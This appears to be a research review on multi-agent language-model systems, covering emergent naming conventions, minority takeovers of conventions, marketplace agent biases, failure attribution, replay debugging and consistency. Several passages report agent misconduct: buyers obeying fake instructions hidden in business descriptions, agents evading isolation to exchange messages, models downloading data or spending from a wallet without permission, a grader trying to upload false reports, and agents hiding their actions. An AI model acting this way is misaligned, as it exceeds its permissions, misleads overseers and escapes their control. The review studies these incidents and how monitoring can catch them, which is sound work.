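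They also tested how easily a minority could overturn an established convention. They started with a group in which every agent remembered only matches on one letter, then added committed agents that always chose the other letter. The last two columns show how many committed agents were needed to convert the rest.

| Model | Lone agents that chose M first (%) | Groups that settled on M (of 40) | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
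|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7 | 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8 | 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2 | 26 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1 | 36 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

The agents' first choices did not differ significantly from an even split, but all 80 groups of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 agents settled on M. The evidence for Claude is weaker. Its groups split 26 to 14, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. Claude's two conventions were also equally hard to overturn.

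The study traced Llama 3.1's preference for M to how agents respond to their history. In their second meeting, agents picked M 48.7% of the time, but in their third they picked it 56.3% of the time. An agent that picked M while its partner picked Q, then switched to Q while its next partner picked M, went back to M 84.8% of the time. An agent with the opposite history went back to Q only 45.1% of the time. This asymmetry makes matches on M more common, and each match gives more agents a reason to stay with M.

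So the preference was already in the model, but asking for a first choice would not have revealed it. Instruction training, which turns a base model into an assistant, doesn't seem to have created it. The base version of Llama 3.1 showed no preference between two random strings of characters in its first choice, but it already leaned 63% towards one of them in the second meeting.

The minority needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% to 67%, compared with about 25% in experiments with people. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned convention Q without any committed agents. These numbers are rough, because each condition had only ten runs (three for Llama 3), and the Llama 3 groups were larger and had shorter memories. But the differences between models are large enough that an operator couldn't safely apply one model's threshold to another.

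### Did the models already know the game?

The naming game appears in many published papers, and the sociologists Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models might be repeating their training data. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that every model they asked treated the game as having only two players. If agents had followed the best two-player strategy, which is to keep the first letter they matched on, different pairs would have kept different letters and the group would never have agreed on one.

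The reply also points out that Llama 3.1 groups abandoned an established convention, although no textbook account of the game would recommend doing so. The models may well have learned from their training text to repeat whatever has just worked. But that habit would apply equally to Q and M, so it can't explain why one letter always won.

A later experiment raises a more serious doubt about how conventions form. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran the game with 12 small open-weight models. Ten formed conventions. In five of those ten, the agents matched in every one of the first 20 meetings that he could check, always on the first name in the list. When he gave each agent the names in a different order, these groups settled on the same name as before but took 75 to 129 meetings instead of 50.

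These agents apparently favoured the same name before they interacted, so their convention would not count as emergent. Flint Ashery and colleagues had ruled this out for Q and M by shuffling the list and measuring first choices. In Bin Tareaf's groups, two models switched convention when the committed minority reached 20%, five needed 30% or 40%, and two did not switch at any share up to 40%.

Evidence on more recent models comes from a simpler task, in which each agent sees its peers' opinions and picks one of two. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) builds on a formula for the chance that an agent picks the first opinion:

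*P*(*m*) = ½[tanh(β*m*) + 1]

Here *m* is the balance of opinion, from −1 when everyone holds the second opinion to 1 when everyone holds the first, and β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority. After everyone chooses again, the expected balance is 2*P* − 1 = tanh(β*m*), which is close to β*m* when opinion is almost evenly split. A small majority therefore grows only if β is above 1. With a β of 1.9, a split of 55 to 45 becomes about 59 to 41, and with a β of 0.8 it shrinks to about 54 to 46.

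For GPT-4o, β falls as the group grows, because the model is less accurate at judging the balance of opinions in a long list. β drops below 1 at about 900 agents, and larger groups no longer reach a consensus. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 count the opinions perfectly and show no such limit, so better models may make very large groups more likely to agree. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) examines how to tell whether a consensus came from reasoning, bias or chance.

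### How group size and contacts change the outcome

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) repeated the two-name game with GPT-4o, QwQ-32B, Phi-4 and Llama 3.1. For the names, they used pairs of words from research on stereotypes, such as "White" and "African". Interaction strengthened some of the agents' initial preferences, reversed a few, and created new ones where the agents had none.

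The outcome often depended on the number of agents. GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African". At the smallest of four group sizes, 62.6% of runs settled on "African", and this rose to 72.0%, 98.1% and 100% at the larger sizes. When the choice was between "straight" and "gay", single Llama agents preferred "straight", but groups of six or more tended towards "gay".

To simulate large groups cheaply, the researchers recorded how likely each model was to choose each name for every possible memory. They then worked out what an extremely large group would do:

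d*x<sub>k</sub>*/d*t* = −*x<sub>k</sub>* + Σ<sub>*i*</sub> Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *x<sub>i</sub>* *x<sub>j</sub>* *P<sub>k</sub>*(*i*, *j*)

Here *x<sub>k</sub>* is the share of agents with memory *k*. The first term counts agents whose memory changes from *k*. The second counts agents whose memory becomes *k*, where *P<sub>k</sub>*(*i*, *j*) is the chance that an agent with memory *i* will have memory *k* after meeting one with memory *j*. The equation predicts which name wins in large groups, so emergent behaviour can be predictable.

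This calculation is possible because the game is tiny. With two names, a meeting has four possible outcomes, so there are 4<sup>5</sup> = 1,024 possible full memories of five meetings. With ten names, there are 100<sup>5</sup>, or ten billion. Agents that email each other have too many possible memories for anyone to list.

A group's behaviour also depends on which agents meet, not only on how each one responds. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) reused the same recorded responses and changed only the agents' contacts. When any of 100,000 GPT-4o agents could meet any other, every run settled on "she" over "he", but when each agent had just four fixed contacts, every run settled on "he". Such reversals occurred in only 2 of 42 combinations of model and word pair, but no test of a single agent could have revealed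 them.

The network also affected how large a minority was needed to overturn a convention. In the network with the most unequal numbers of contacts, the median minority needed was 16% when its members had random positions, 3% when they had the best-connected positions, and 35% when they had the worst-connected ones. An attacker who controlled a few well-connected agents could therefore have more influence than one who controlled many poorly connected agents, without altering any of the others.

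### Buyers that take the first offer

A market is a more practical setting to look for emergent behaviour. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source simulation from Microsoft in which buying agents acted for customers and selling agents acted for restaurants or building contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A buying agent could search for businesses, ask them questions, receive offers and pay, but it didn't know in advance which restaurants had, say, both the right dish and live music.

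The benefit to a customer was

*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*

where *P* is the price paid, and *F* is 1 if the purchase met every requirement and 0 if it missed any. The researchers set the value *V* at twice the average price of the items the customer wanted. If a dish cost $11 on average, a customer who paid $10 at a suitable restaurant gained $12, while one who paid $8 at a restaurant without live music lost $8.

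When the program gave each buyer the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total benefit to customers. With ordinary search, going from 3 results to 100 lowered that benefit by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however long the list was.

Buyers also strongly favoured the first offer to arrive. They accepted it 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and market, and almost never accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of being first at 10 to 30 times, though it was only 4.5 times (60% against 13.3%) when GPT-4.1 hired contractors.

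Even that smaller gap would change what a business should spend money on. If each sale earns a $10 profit, a business makes an average of $1.33 per customer when its offer arrives third and $6 when it arrives first. Moving from third to first would be worth up to $4.67 per customer, even if the money went on faster software that did nothing for the quality of the work. If every business did the same, someone would still come third, and customers would be no better off.

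This race for speed would be an emergent effect, since it requires businesses to respond to each other. The experiment couldn't test this prediction, because the simulated market was static and the sellers didn't learn from lost sales.

The preference for first offers is a property of single agents, since a developer could find it by giving one buyer three identical offers in sequence. So is the buyers' weakness for fake instructions hidden in a business's description. When the buyers ran on GPT-4o, these instructions often diverted all payments to the cheating business. The harm from longer lists is harder to classify. Bansal and colleagues suspect that buyers contact unsuitable businesses and then accept whichever offer comes back first. If so, the loss depends on both the buyer's habit and which businesses answer quickly.

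A marketplace could weaken the incentive without retraining any model by holding all offers until a deadline and then showing them together in random order. Bansal and colleagues did not test this, but there is some reason to expect it to work, because most models showed little preference for businesses listed first in search results. But Qwen3-4B picked the third of three identical businesses more than half the time, so the order would have to be randomized for each customer.

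### Abilities that the members lack

Emergence can also be useful. Miehling and colleagues, at IBM Research, argue that developers who study only the model underestimate both the capabilities and the risks of a system of agents. They define agency as acting towards an objective, representing how actions lead to outcomes, and adapting when that relationship changes. A thermostat doesn't qualify because it can't adapt. In their view, a language model represents how its actions lead to outcomes only weakly, because it has learned only associations.

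They propose that a system of such models could still reason about causes, and even monitor its own thinking, as its agents interact with each other, with people and with the outside world. If so, the 2025 review would be wrong to assume that teams of agents with poor causal understanding must share that weakness.

The million-step run supports the general idea, because voting gave groups of agents a reliability that one agent lacked. This reliability meets the test for emergence, although it came from a voting rule the researchers designed, not from anything the agents worked out together.

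Emergent causal reasoning has less support. The position paper by Miehling and colleagues draws its mechanisms from fields such as psychology and biology. The agents that repaired simulated greenhouses did learn about causes from experiments, but each worked alone. To show that a group adds something, a researcher would have to compare it with a single agent that had the same experiments and computation.

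### Tracing a crash to particular actions

When a simulated group of agents does something extreme, it can be hard to tell which agents were responsible. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (Tang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for dividing the blame for an event, such as a market crash, among all the actions that came before it. The method was developed for simulations of economies, financial markets and social networks.

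The method uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing a reward among players. The program reruns the simulation many times, keeping some of the original actions and replacing the rest with safe ones chosen by experts. An action's score is how much, on average, adding it to the actions already kept raises the final risk.

For example, suppose agents A and B each make one large trade, creating a risk of 60. If both had made safe trades instead, the risk would be 0. It would be 10 if only A had made its large trade and 20 if only B had. Adding A's trade raises the risk by 10 if it comes first and by 40 if it comes second, so A's score is the average, 25. B's trade adds 20 or 50, so its score is 35. The scores add up to 60, half of which arises only when the large trades occur together.

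Four agents acting over five steps make 20 actions, which already gives more than a million combinations to rerun. Tang and colleagues therefore used random samples. With a sample size of 1,000, the estimated scores closely matched the exact ones.

Most of the risk usually built up long before the event in the simulated economies, but appeared just before it in the financial markets and social networks. Tang and colleagues also report that a few agents and types of behaviour contributed most of the risk. If this holds in real systems, an operator might prevent a crash by restricting those agents. But they mostly used small or old models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku.

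The scores also depend on which actions the experts consider safe. A large purchase may get a different score if the safe alternative is a small purchase than if it is no purchase. A high score doesn't prove that an agent malfunctioned, since both trades in the example might have been reasonable on their own. The method also needs a simulation that it can rerun with different actions, which nobody has for a real market.

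### What testing and limits can do

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn organisations that agents that are safe individually may not be safe together. Testing each agent separately would still reveal some of the dangers they list. For example, if all of a company's agents run on similar models, one confusing input may make them all fail at once. A tester could find that input with a single agent and would miss only the scale of the damage.

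Other dangers depend on how agents change each other's prompts. The Llama agents passed a reasonable test for bias when they had no history, but became biased after a few ordinary interactions. Certifying the group as unbiased based on that test would therefore have been a mistake, even though the test was accurate for each agent on its own.

Reid and colleagues recommend starting with simulations and gradually exposing the system to situations where mistakes have consequences. A simulation can reveal group behaviour before it does harm, and lets developers change one thing at a time. But it covers only the conditions developers thought to include. In Bin Tareaf's experiments, presenting the agents' personal descriptions as a table instead of a sentence cut the share of Phi-3 groups that formed a convention from 90% to zero. Rare failures are also easy to miss. If 1,000 independent runs show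 no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%.

Staged release tests agents in real rather than simulated conditions while the stakes are low, but a small group may behave differently from a large one. A pilot with four Llama agents would not have revealed the reversal that began at six. An operator therefore has to repeat the tests as the group grows and remain able to shrink it.

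None of these studies documents a 2026 event outside the laboratory that clearly passes the test, so we can't tell from them how often emergent behaviour causes trouble in ordinary use. Passaro and colleagues mention Moltbook, a social platform where hundreds of thousands of agents have formed communities with a strongly hierarchical structure, but we can't tell from that description whether the hierarchy differs from what the agents' separate habits would produce. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that a group of OpenAI agents reached milestones none could have reached alone, but that incident began in the company's own testing.

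Operators can also limit which agents communicate, how often, and how many others each can reach. Removing highly connected agents would take away an attacker's easiest targets. But fewer connections don't always make a group safer. In simulations by Passaro and colleagues, a random minority of 12.2% could typically overturn GPT-4o's preferred convention when each agent had four contacts, compared with 16.6% when everyone could meet. Llama 3.1 showed the opposite effect, with a minority of 30.7% needed when each agent had four contacts and 23.7% when everyone could meet. Agents in sparse networks also took up to 12 times as long to agree, which matters if they need to coordinate work.

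Such limits work only if the agents can't get around them. OpenAI had meant to isolate the roughly 1,200 agents in the July incident from one another, but the agents found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

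## Debugging: finding which agent and which step caused a failure

To find out how the agents in the July incident went wrong, an investigator has to find the few messages that mattered among more than 70,000. Researchers use the term failure attribution for finding the agent and the step that caused a run to fail. It can be hard even when a single agent has taken only forty steps.

### Why ordinary debugging fails

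To fix a crash, a programmer usually reruns the program on the same input, finds the line where it stops and changes that line. This works badly for agents, because the second run may go differently from the first. The fault may also be in text, such as a summary that leaves out a nut allergy, while all the code works as intended. And an agent often carries on after its mistake. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an ordinary program raises an exception at the point of failure, whereas the effects of an agent's bad decision may appear only many steps later.

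Some of the variation between runs is deliberate, because the software picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A developer can switch this off by setting the temperature to 0, which makes the software always pick the most probable token, but the output still varies. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes sending a Qwen3 model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one came up only 78 times, so two answers picked at random would match less than 8% of the time.

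The cause is rounding. On a computer, (0.1 + 10<sup>20</sup>) − 10<sup>20</sup> gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost when added to such a large number, but 0.1 + (10<sup>20</sup> − 10<sup>20</sup>) gives 0.1, so the order of additions matters. A server processes many users' requests in a batch, and the batch size affects the order in which it adds numbers. Traffic on the server can therefore slightly change the model's probabilities, and when two tokens are almost tied, the model may choose a different one. The answers about Feynman were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as Queens, New York, and 8 gave it as New York City.

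One run of an agent might say "Queens" where another says "New York City". Both are true, and a reader would hardly notice the difference. But an agent's reply becomes part of its next prompt. If each run then searches for the place it named, the two get different results and may never return to the same path.

Thinking Machines changed the software so that it adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers then matched. In a speed test, the better version of this fix took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the ordinary software. Developers who run their own models can get repeatable output this way, but it takes more computing time. Customers of a commercial service can't make this change, and it doesn't help if a website has changed since the first run.

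### The decisive error

Much of the research on failure attribution starts from Who&When, a benchmark that Zhang, Yin and colleagues introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). In Who&When, as in *AgentHallu*, the decisive error is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, and the responsible agent is the one that took that step.

Who&When contains 184 logs of failed runs by teams of GPT-4o agents. In 126 of them, a program called CaptainAgent had assembled the team. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a team that people designed by hand. Human annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log, and the researchers then tried three ways of getting a language model to do the same:

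- **Whole log:** the model reads everything at once and names the agent and the step.
- **Step by step:** the model sees the log grow by one step at a time and says whether the latest step was the decisive error. The search stops at the first yes.
- **Binary search:** the model says which half of the log contains the error, then reads only that half and divides it again, until one step is left.

Overall, the best score was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. Reading the whole log at once worked best for naming the agent, while going through it step by step worked best for naming the step. The agent is easier to guess because a team may have only three or four members but take dozens of steps.

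Results also depended heavily on the logs. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) gives the original step accuracies as 8.8% on logs from the hand-designed team and 25.5% on the other set. On the hand-designed team's logs, *Who Broke the System?* (2026) found that many of a small model's answers missed the correct step by more than 30 steps.

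Finding the approximate location of the step that caused a failure can still save an engineer some reading. *DeFA* (2026) repeated the step-by-step method with three models, which identified the exact step in only 22% to 27% of the logs but came within three steps of it in about 60%.

### One log worked by hand

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, give a log that is simple enough to check by hand. An agent in the simulated back office of an online shop had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. It took 44 steps, of which these were the last six:

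39. Refund €134.10 on one order.
40. Refund €26.55 on a second order.
41. Refund €26.97 on a third.
42. Refund €2.66 on a fourth.
43. Email the customer about the compensation.
44. Declare the task complete.

All of these calls succeeded, so there is no error message to start from. But the run failed an automatic check because the email to the customer was missing or incomplete. The refunds passed the same check, which compares them to the cent. Step 43 is the obvious candidate, since a better email there should have made the run succeed. Under the definition, though, the step to find is the earliest one whose correction would have done so. If the agent wrote a bad email because it had failed to look something up, correcting that earlier omission would also have made the run succeed.

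Replay can test both ideas. Canale and Soulis asked 13 models to choose one step and one replacement action, without telling them what the check had found. For each suggestion, a program restored the shop to its state just before that step, carried out the new action and let the same agent continue. It did this five times, then did the same five times with the agent's original action as a control. The score is

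repair = success rate after the new action − success rate after the original action

| Suggestion | Models | Successes with new action | Successes with original action | Repair (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better email at step 43 | 7 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| Better email at step 43 | 2 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
| Look up a particular order at step 34 | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Look up a different order at step 34 | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
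| Change the refund at step 42 | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

The decisive error is at step 34 if three successes in five count as turning failure into success, and at step 43 otherwise. A shop manager who wants to settle this customer's case would correct the email, but an engineer who wants to prevent similar cases might learn more from step 34.

In the last row, repeating the refund unchanged and letting the agent continue worked three times out of five, presumably because the agent wrote a new, correct email. Without this control, almost any suggestion for step 42 that left the refund alone would have looked like a partial repair. The actual suggestion replaced a correct refund with a wrong one.

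The same log also gives a rough idea of what the three reading methods cost. Steps in this benchmark average about 217 tokens. If each method ends at step 43, it reads the following amounts:

| Method | Calls to the model | Steps read in total | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log | 1 | 44 | 10,000 |
| Binary search | 5 | 44 + 22 + 11 + 5 + 2 = 84 | 18,000 |
| Step by step | 43 | 1 + 2 + … + 43 = 946 | 206,000 |

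Step-by-step reading takes a lot of compute because the model rereads the beginning of the log on every call. Binary search takes much less, but it discards half of the log each time, and that half may contain the evidence. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) describes an agent in a text game that declared a book ready to be put in its place before it had found the book. Only an earlier step reveals the mistake, so the model can't see it if the search has discarded that step.

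### Trained tracers and their shortcuts

*AgenTracer* (2026) presents a small model trained to find decisive errors. Its developers created labelled examples by changing steps in failed runs and replaying the rest, and by planting faults in runs. According to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), they started from Qwen3-8B and used about 2,500 failed runs. On Who&When, the model beat the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet by up to 18.18%. *StepFinder* (2026) uses a language model only to turn the text of each step into numbers, which is faster and cheaper than asking a model to analyse the log.

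Newer general-purpose models also do better than those of 2025. *CatchBench* found that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, given the whole log, identified the decisive step 45% to 50% of the time on the 126 logs from automatically assembled teams. Random guessing would be right about 12% of the time.

A model can score well without understanding the failure. *Who&When Pro* (2026) contains 12,326 failed runs, each with a planted error. Its pipeline replays the beginning of a successful run exactly and then injects one error. *ReCast* (2026) adds that the pipeline keeps a run only if the error makes it fail. The cause is therefore known, which is an advantage over labels from people who only read the log.

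But planting an error can leave other traces. Xu and Gao found that in 310 of 311 runs from one of the systems, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the planted error, so a rule that picks the last step with any reasoning is right 99.7% of the time. Models trained on the planted-error labels scored 99.7% to 100%. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps, the trained models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. Models without this training had scored only 56% to 59%, but they lost at most 9 points. AgenTracer also learned partly from planted faults, so it would be worth testing the same way.

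Planted errors may also be a poor substitute for the errors agents make themselves. On another benchmark, a simple program that looks only at the words of the current step tied with GPT-4.1 overall, at 50.3%. The program did better on planted errors (65.7% against 48.1%) but much worse on the agents' own errors (20.0% against 54.5%).

Naagarajan and Streif found that always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on the data they examined. Many of the failed runs came from customer-service tests in which the agent stopped or handed the customer over to a person. The agent could still have reached the goal, so no step had made failure unavoidable, and by convention the label went to the point where the agent gave up. Replay could confirm a step that put the goal out of reach in only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%).

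### Is this good enough to act on?

Replay avoids the problem of labels, because any suggestion that works counts as a success. Canale and Soulis tested their 13 models on 62 failures by small agents, choosing runs that kept failing when the agent tried again. Grok 4.7 had the highest average repair, at 51.3 points, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol at 45.2, GPT-6 Astra at 42.9 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 36.1. The ranking is weak evidence of which model is best, because none of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the Claude models ran below their maximum effort. Raising the effort improved Claude Haiku 5.5 from 32.3 to 47.4.

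Always choosing the last step, a shortcut that works very well on labels, did badly here. When the researchers made GPT-6.1 Sol change the last step of every run, its average repair score fell from 45.2 to 28.1 points. For five of the 62 failures, no model found a repair. Some of these may have contained several independent mistakes, which changing a single action could not fix.

Models now identify the failing step accurately enough to show an engineer where to start reading. They can also usefully suggest repairs when a developer can replay the run, because a wrong suggestion then wastes only a few more runs. But it would be rash to retrain or remove an agent because a model identified it as the cause, or to apply a suggested repair directly to a live system. The model may also give a different answer the next time. When Canale and Soulis gave GPT-6 Luna the same failures twice, it chose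 the same step only 74% of the time.

Preventing a failure also takes a somewhat different skill from explaining one. In a second test, models watched runs without knowing the outcome and could replace one action just before the agent did something irreversible, such as issuing a refund. Gemini 3.8 Flash raised the success rate of failing runs by 45.5 points, and the small DeepSeek V4.1 Flash raised it by 43.5. GPT-6.1 Sol raised it by only 30.6, although it had been among the best at explaining the same failures afterwards. In 81% of its interventions, it had the agent look something up, and it often intervened early, which left the agent free to make the same mistake later. Each of the five models also intervened in 1 to 8 of the 25 runs that would have succeeded anyway, though this did little harm.

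### How far people agree

If experts disagree about the decisive step, a model can't match all of them. Estimates of how often this happens differ widely. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people annotated each of 486 failed runs, and at least two agreed on 98.2% of the customer-service runs and 91.9% of the much longer software repairs. But *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that three experts disagreed in up to about 60% of cases.

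These results conflict less than they seem to. If each of three annotators independently picks the most obvious step 80% of the time, at least two will pick it in 90% of runs, but all three will do so in only 51%. In and colleagues also let their experts mark any number of steps in a run, which gave them more chances to differ.

Experts sometimes disagree about which step caused a failure because they have different ideas about how the agents should have worked. One expert may think the team should have searched the web first, and so blame the step where an agent started writing code. Another may think starting with code was fine and blame a later bug. For such cases, In and colleagues keep both answers and rank the steps by how many experts marked them, so a developer can begin with the steps every expert marked.

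They also argue that models scored poorly in earlier studies because those studies assumed a single right answer, not because the models couldn't find errors. This is probably part of the explanation, since a benchmark with one label marks a reasonable alternative as wrong, but it can't be all of it. The replay test accepts every repair that works, and the best model's suggestions still led to success only 55.8% of the time.

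### Incidents that OpenAI found late

Most of these experiments begin with a run already known to have failed. However, OpenAI took months to learn about some of the unauthorised actions by its agents that it disclosed in September and October 2026. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counts 19 cases on the company's disclosures page. Most took place in May or June, with the earliest in January and the latest on October 6. The four cases added in mid-October all dated from June, and OpenAI learned about three of them only in August or September.

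| What happened | When | When it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Agents edited an outside wiki | From May 24 | A wiki moderator noticed in June, and OpenAI made a public statement in September |
| A model downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website without permission | June | OpenAI disclosed it in October |
| A model paid for something from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it | June 26 | OpenAI discovered it in September |
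| A model working as an automated grader tried to upload false reports about an evaluation | October 6 | OpenAI had disclosed it by October 16 |

TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that in July Anthropic disclosed three cases of unauthorised access, one of which had gone undetected for months.

In at least two of OpenAI's cases, the company had logged clear warnings, but nobody acted on them for months. The model that took the hospital data wrote more than once about whether its actions were ethical, and then continued. The model that used the wallet also produced text questioning whether it had permission.

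Better log analysis would not have made the wiki incident public any sooner, because someone at OpenAI probably knew about it by June 22. SiliconANGLE reports that visitors from OpenAI's own network appeared on the wiki on June 21 and that the editing stopped the next day. OpenAI said it had treated the incident as a matter for research rather than security. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company added that the field has no clear standard for reporting misbehaviour during training and testing.

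### Reading logs at scale

No company can have people read all its agents' logs, so other models do most of the reading. According to *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents Revealing Misalignment Risks*, an OpenAI system reviewed tens of millions of runs by the company's internal coding agents and flagged misbehaviour within 30 minutes. That is hard to reconcile with a delay of three months unless many runs fell outside the system. After the incidents, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations, which suggests that many runs had not been covered.

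Monitoring more runs produces more false alarms. Suppose a company runs agents 10 million times and 1,000 of those runs contain serious misconduct. A monitor that catches 90% of the bad runs and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the good ones would flag 900 bad runs and 9,999 good ones, so about 92% of its alarms would be false. Checking every alarm at ten minutes each would take one person around 1,800 hours. Naagarajan and Streif, who had to accept false alarms on 10% of good runs with their own monitor, recommend using monitors to decide which runs people should read first.

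A monitor can also misjudge a log even when it has the right one. In the hospital case, the automated grader marked some of the model's responses incorrect and others correct. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, argues that when a grader misses cheating during training, it rewards the model for cheating and makes it more likely to cheat again.

People may also not know what to look for. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to find unexpected kinds of misbehaviour from the way users respond. A user's annoyance is a useful signal in ordinary use, but a test that runs without a user lacks that signal, and the first person to notice a failure may be a stranger, such as the wiki moderator.

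### What logging, typed messages and replay fix

A useful log records what each agent received as well as what it wrote. If a catering agent orders peanut sauce for a guest with a nut allergy, an engineer has to read the agent's prompt, not just its output, to learn whether it ignored the allergy or was never told about it. TraceElephant, a benchmark from *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), stores this context for every step. Canale and Soulis cite its finding that full records and reproducible environments make it easier to attribute failures.

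Typed messages can expose some errors as they happen. They have fixed fields, such as the number of guests, the date and any allergies, which an ordinary program can check. If the orchestrator leaves the allergy field empty, the program can refuse to pass the message on, so the error is caught where it occurs, before the dinner. But this check can miss a wrong value that looks plausible. The model that suggested changing the refund at step 42 filled in the form properly, but the amount was wrong. The check also doesn't cover free text, such as the email that contained the mistake in the shop log.

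The best way to test an explanation of a failure is to change the suspected step and replay the run from there. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) points out that rerunning a whole task is expensive and hard to interpret, since the new run may diverge for reasons unrelated to the change. Holding everything before the changed step fixed removes much of this noise, and repeating the continuation several times reduces what remains.

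The hard part is restoring the agent's environment to its earlier state. Canale and Soulis could restore the exact state because their shop was a simulation. Their program repeated every earlier action and checked that each result matched the record. Developers can't unsend a real email or return the stock market to yesterday's state. They can feed the agent the tool results from the log, but this works only until the agent makes a call that isn't in the log.

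### Why a stated reason may not be the cause

Agents often record a reason for what they do, but that reason may not fully explain the action. In the shop log, all four refunds have the reason "late delivery". That is true of each one, but it doesn't explain why one was for €134.10 and another for €2.66, so it wouldn't help an engineer who was looking for a wrong amount.

Longer explanations can mislead too. The model that used the cryptocurrency wallet wrote that the money was "effectively abandoned". It may have paid because it had concluded this, or it may have been going to pay anyway and wrote this to justify it. The log would look the same in both cases. The shopping agent that bought 72 eggs gave two different accounts of its mistake within one conversation.

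Some agents also hide what they have done. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against a user's intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. METR collected these cases because the agents had misbehaved, so we can't infer from them how often agents deceive people in ordinary work. But someone investigating a serious incident is dealing with this kind of case, and should check the agent's account against the record of its actions.

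Agents' stated reasoning is still worth logging. When Xu and Gao removed it from the logs, the accuracy of three untrained models fell by 42 to 46 percentage points. The errors in these logs were planted, which probably made the reasoning unusually revealing, so the effect may be smaller for natural failures.

With replay, a developer can test the reason a model gives for an action. In the wallet case, she could restore a simulated copy of the run, add a note that the money belongs to someone who is still using it, and let the model continue several times. If the model pays just as often as before, the belief that the money was abandoned did not cause the payment.

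## Consistency: whether more capable agents are also more reliable

Consistency means getting the same outcome when repeating the same task, and we can't work it out from an average success rate. When Canale and Soulis replayed the shop run from step 43 without changing anything, the agent succeeded once in five attempts. A manager who tested it only once might have seen that success and trusted the agent with customers.

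### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Suppose an agent completes a task with probability *p* and its attempts are independent. In *k* attempts,

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

P(success every time) = *p<sup>k</sup>*

Researchers call the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in k attempts pass@k, and the chance that it succeeds in all of them pass^k. An agent that is right 90% of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in eight attempts, but it will succeed in all eight only 43% of the time. Pass@k is the relevant measure for a programmer who can test eight versions of a repair and needs only one that works, while pass^k is the relevant measure for an airline whose agent must correctly answer the same refund request from eight customers.

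*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) measured both rates on 100 everyday tasks, modelled on common kinds of request among over 10 million that people had sent to their AI assistants. The agent starts with a folder of messy, sometimes conflicting files, typically about 190. The November version covered 12 models and 53,100 attempts. The December version covers 19 models in up to five harnesses, with three attempts at each of three effort settings, for a total of 84,600 attempts.

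| | One attempt (%) | At least one of three (%) | All three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5 | 75.1 | 48.8 |
| An agent with a 62.5% chance on every task | 62.5 | 94.7 | 24.4 |
| Average of all models and harnesses | 42.9 | 59.9 | 26.5 |

Astra passed all three attempts on about half the tasks, failed all three on a quarter, and had mixed results on the rest. Its failures were therefore concentrated on particular tasks, which makes retrying less useful than the formula suggests, but a user could learn which tasks not to give it. Some of the mixed results may come from inconsistent grading, since another language model judged 90 of the 100 tasks.

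The grading was also strict. In one task, the agent had to recommend a restaurant that everyone could reach, afford and eat at, and to name the files that supported its choice. The agent chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts, but only 220 attempts passed, and 518 failed only because the agent left out a source.

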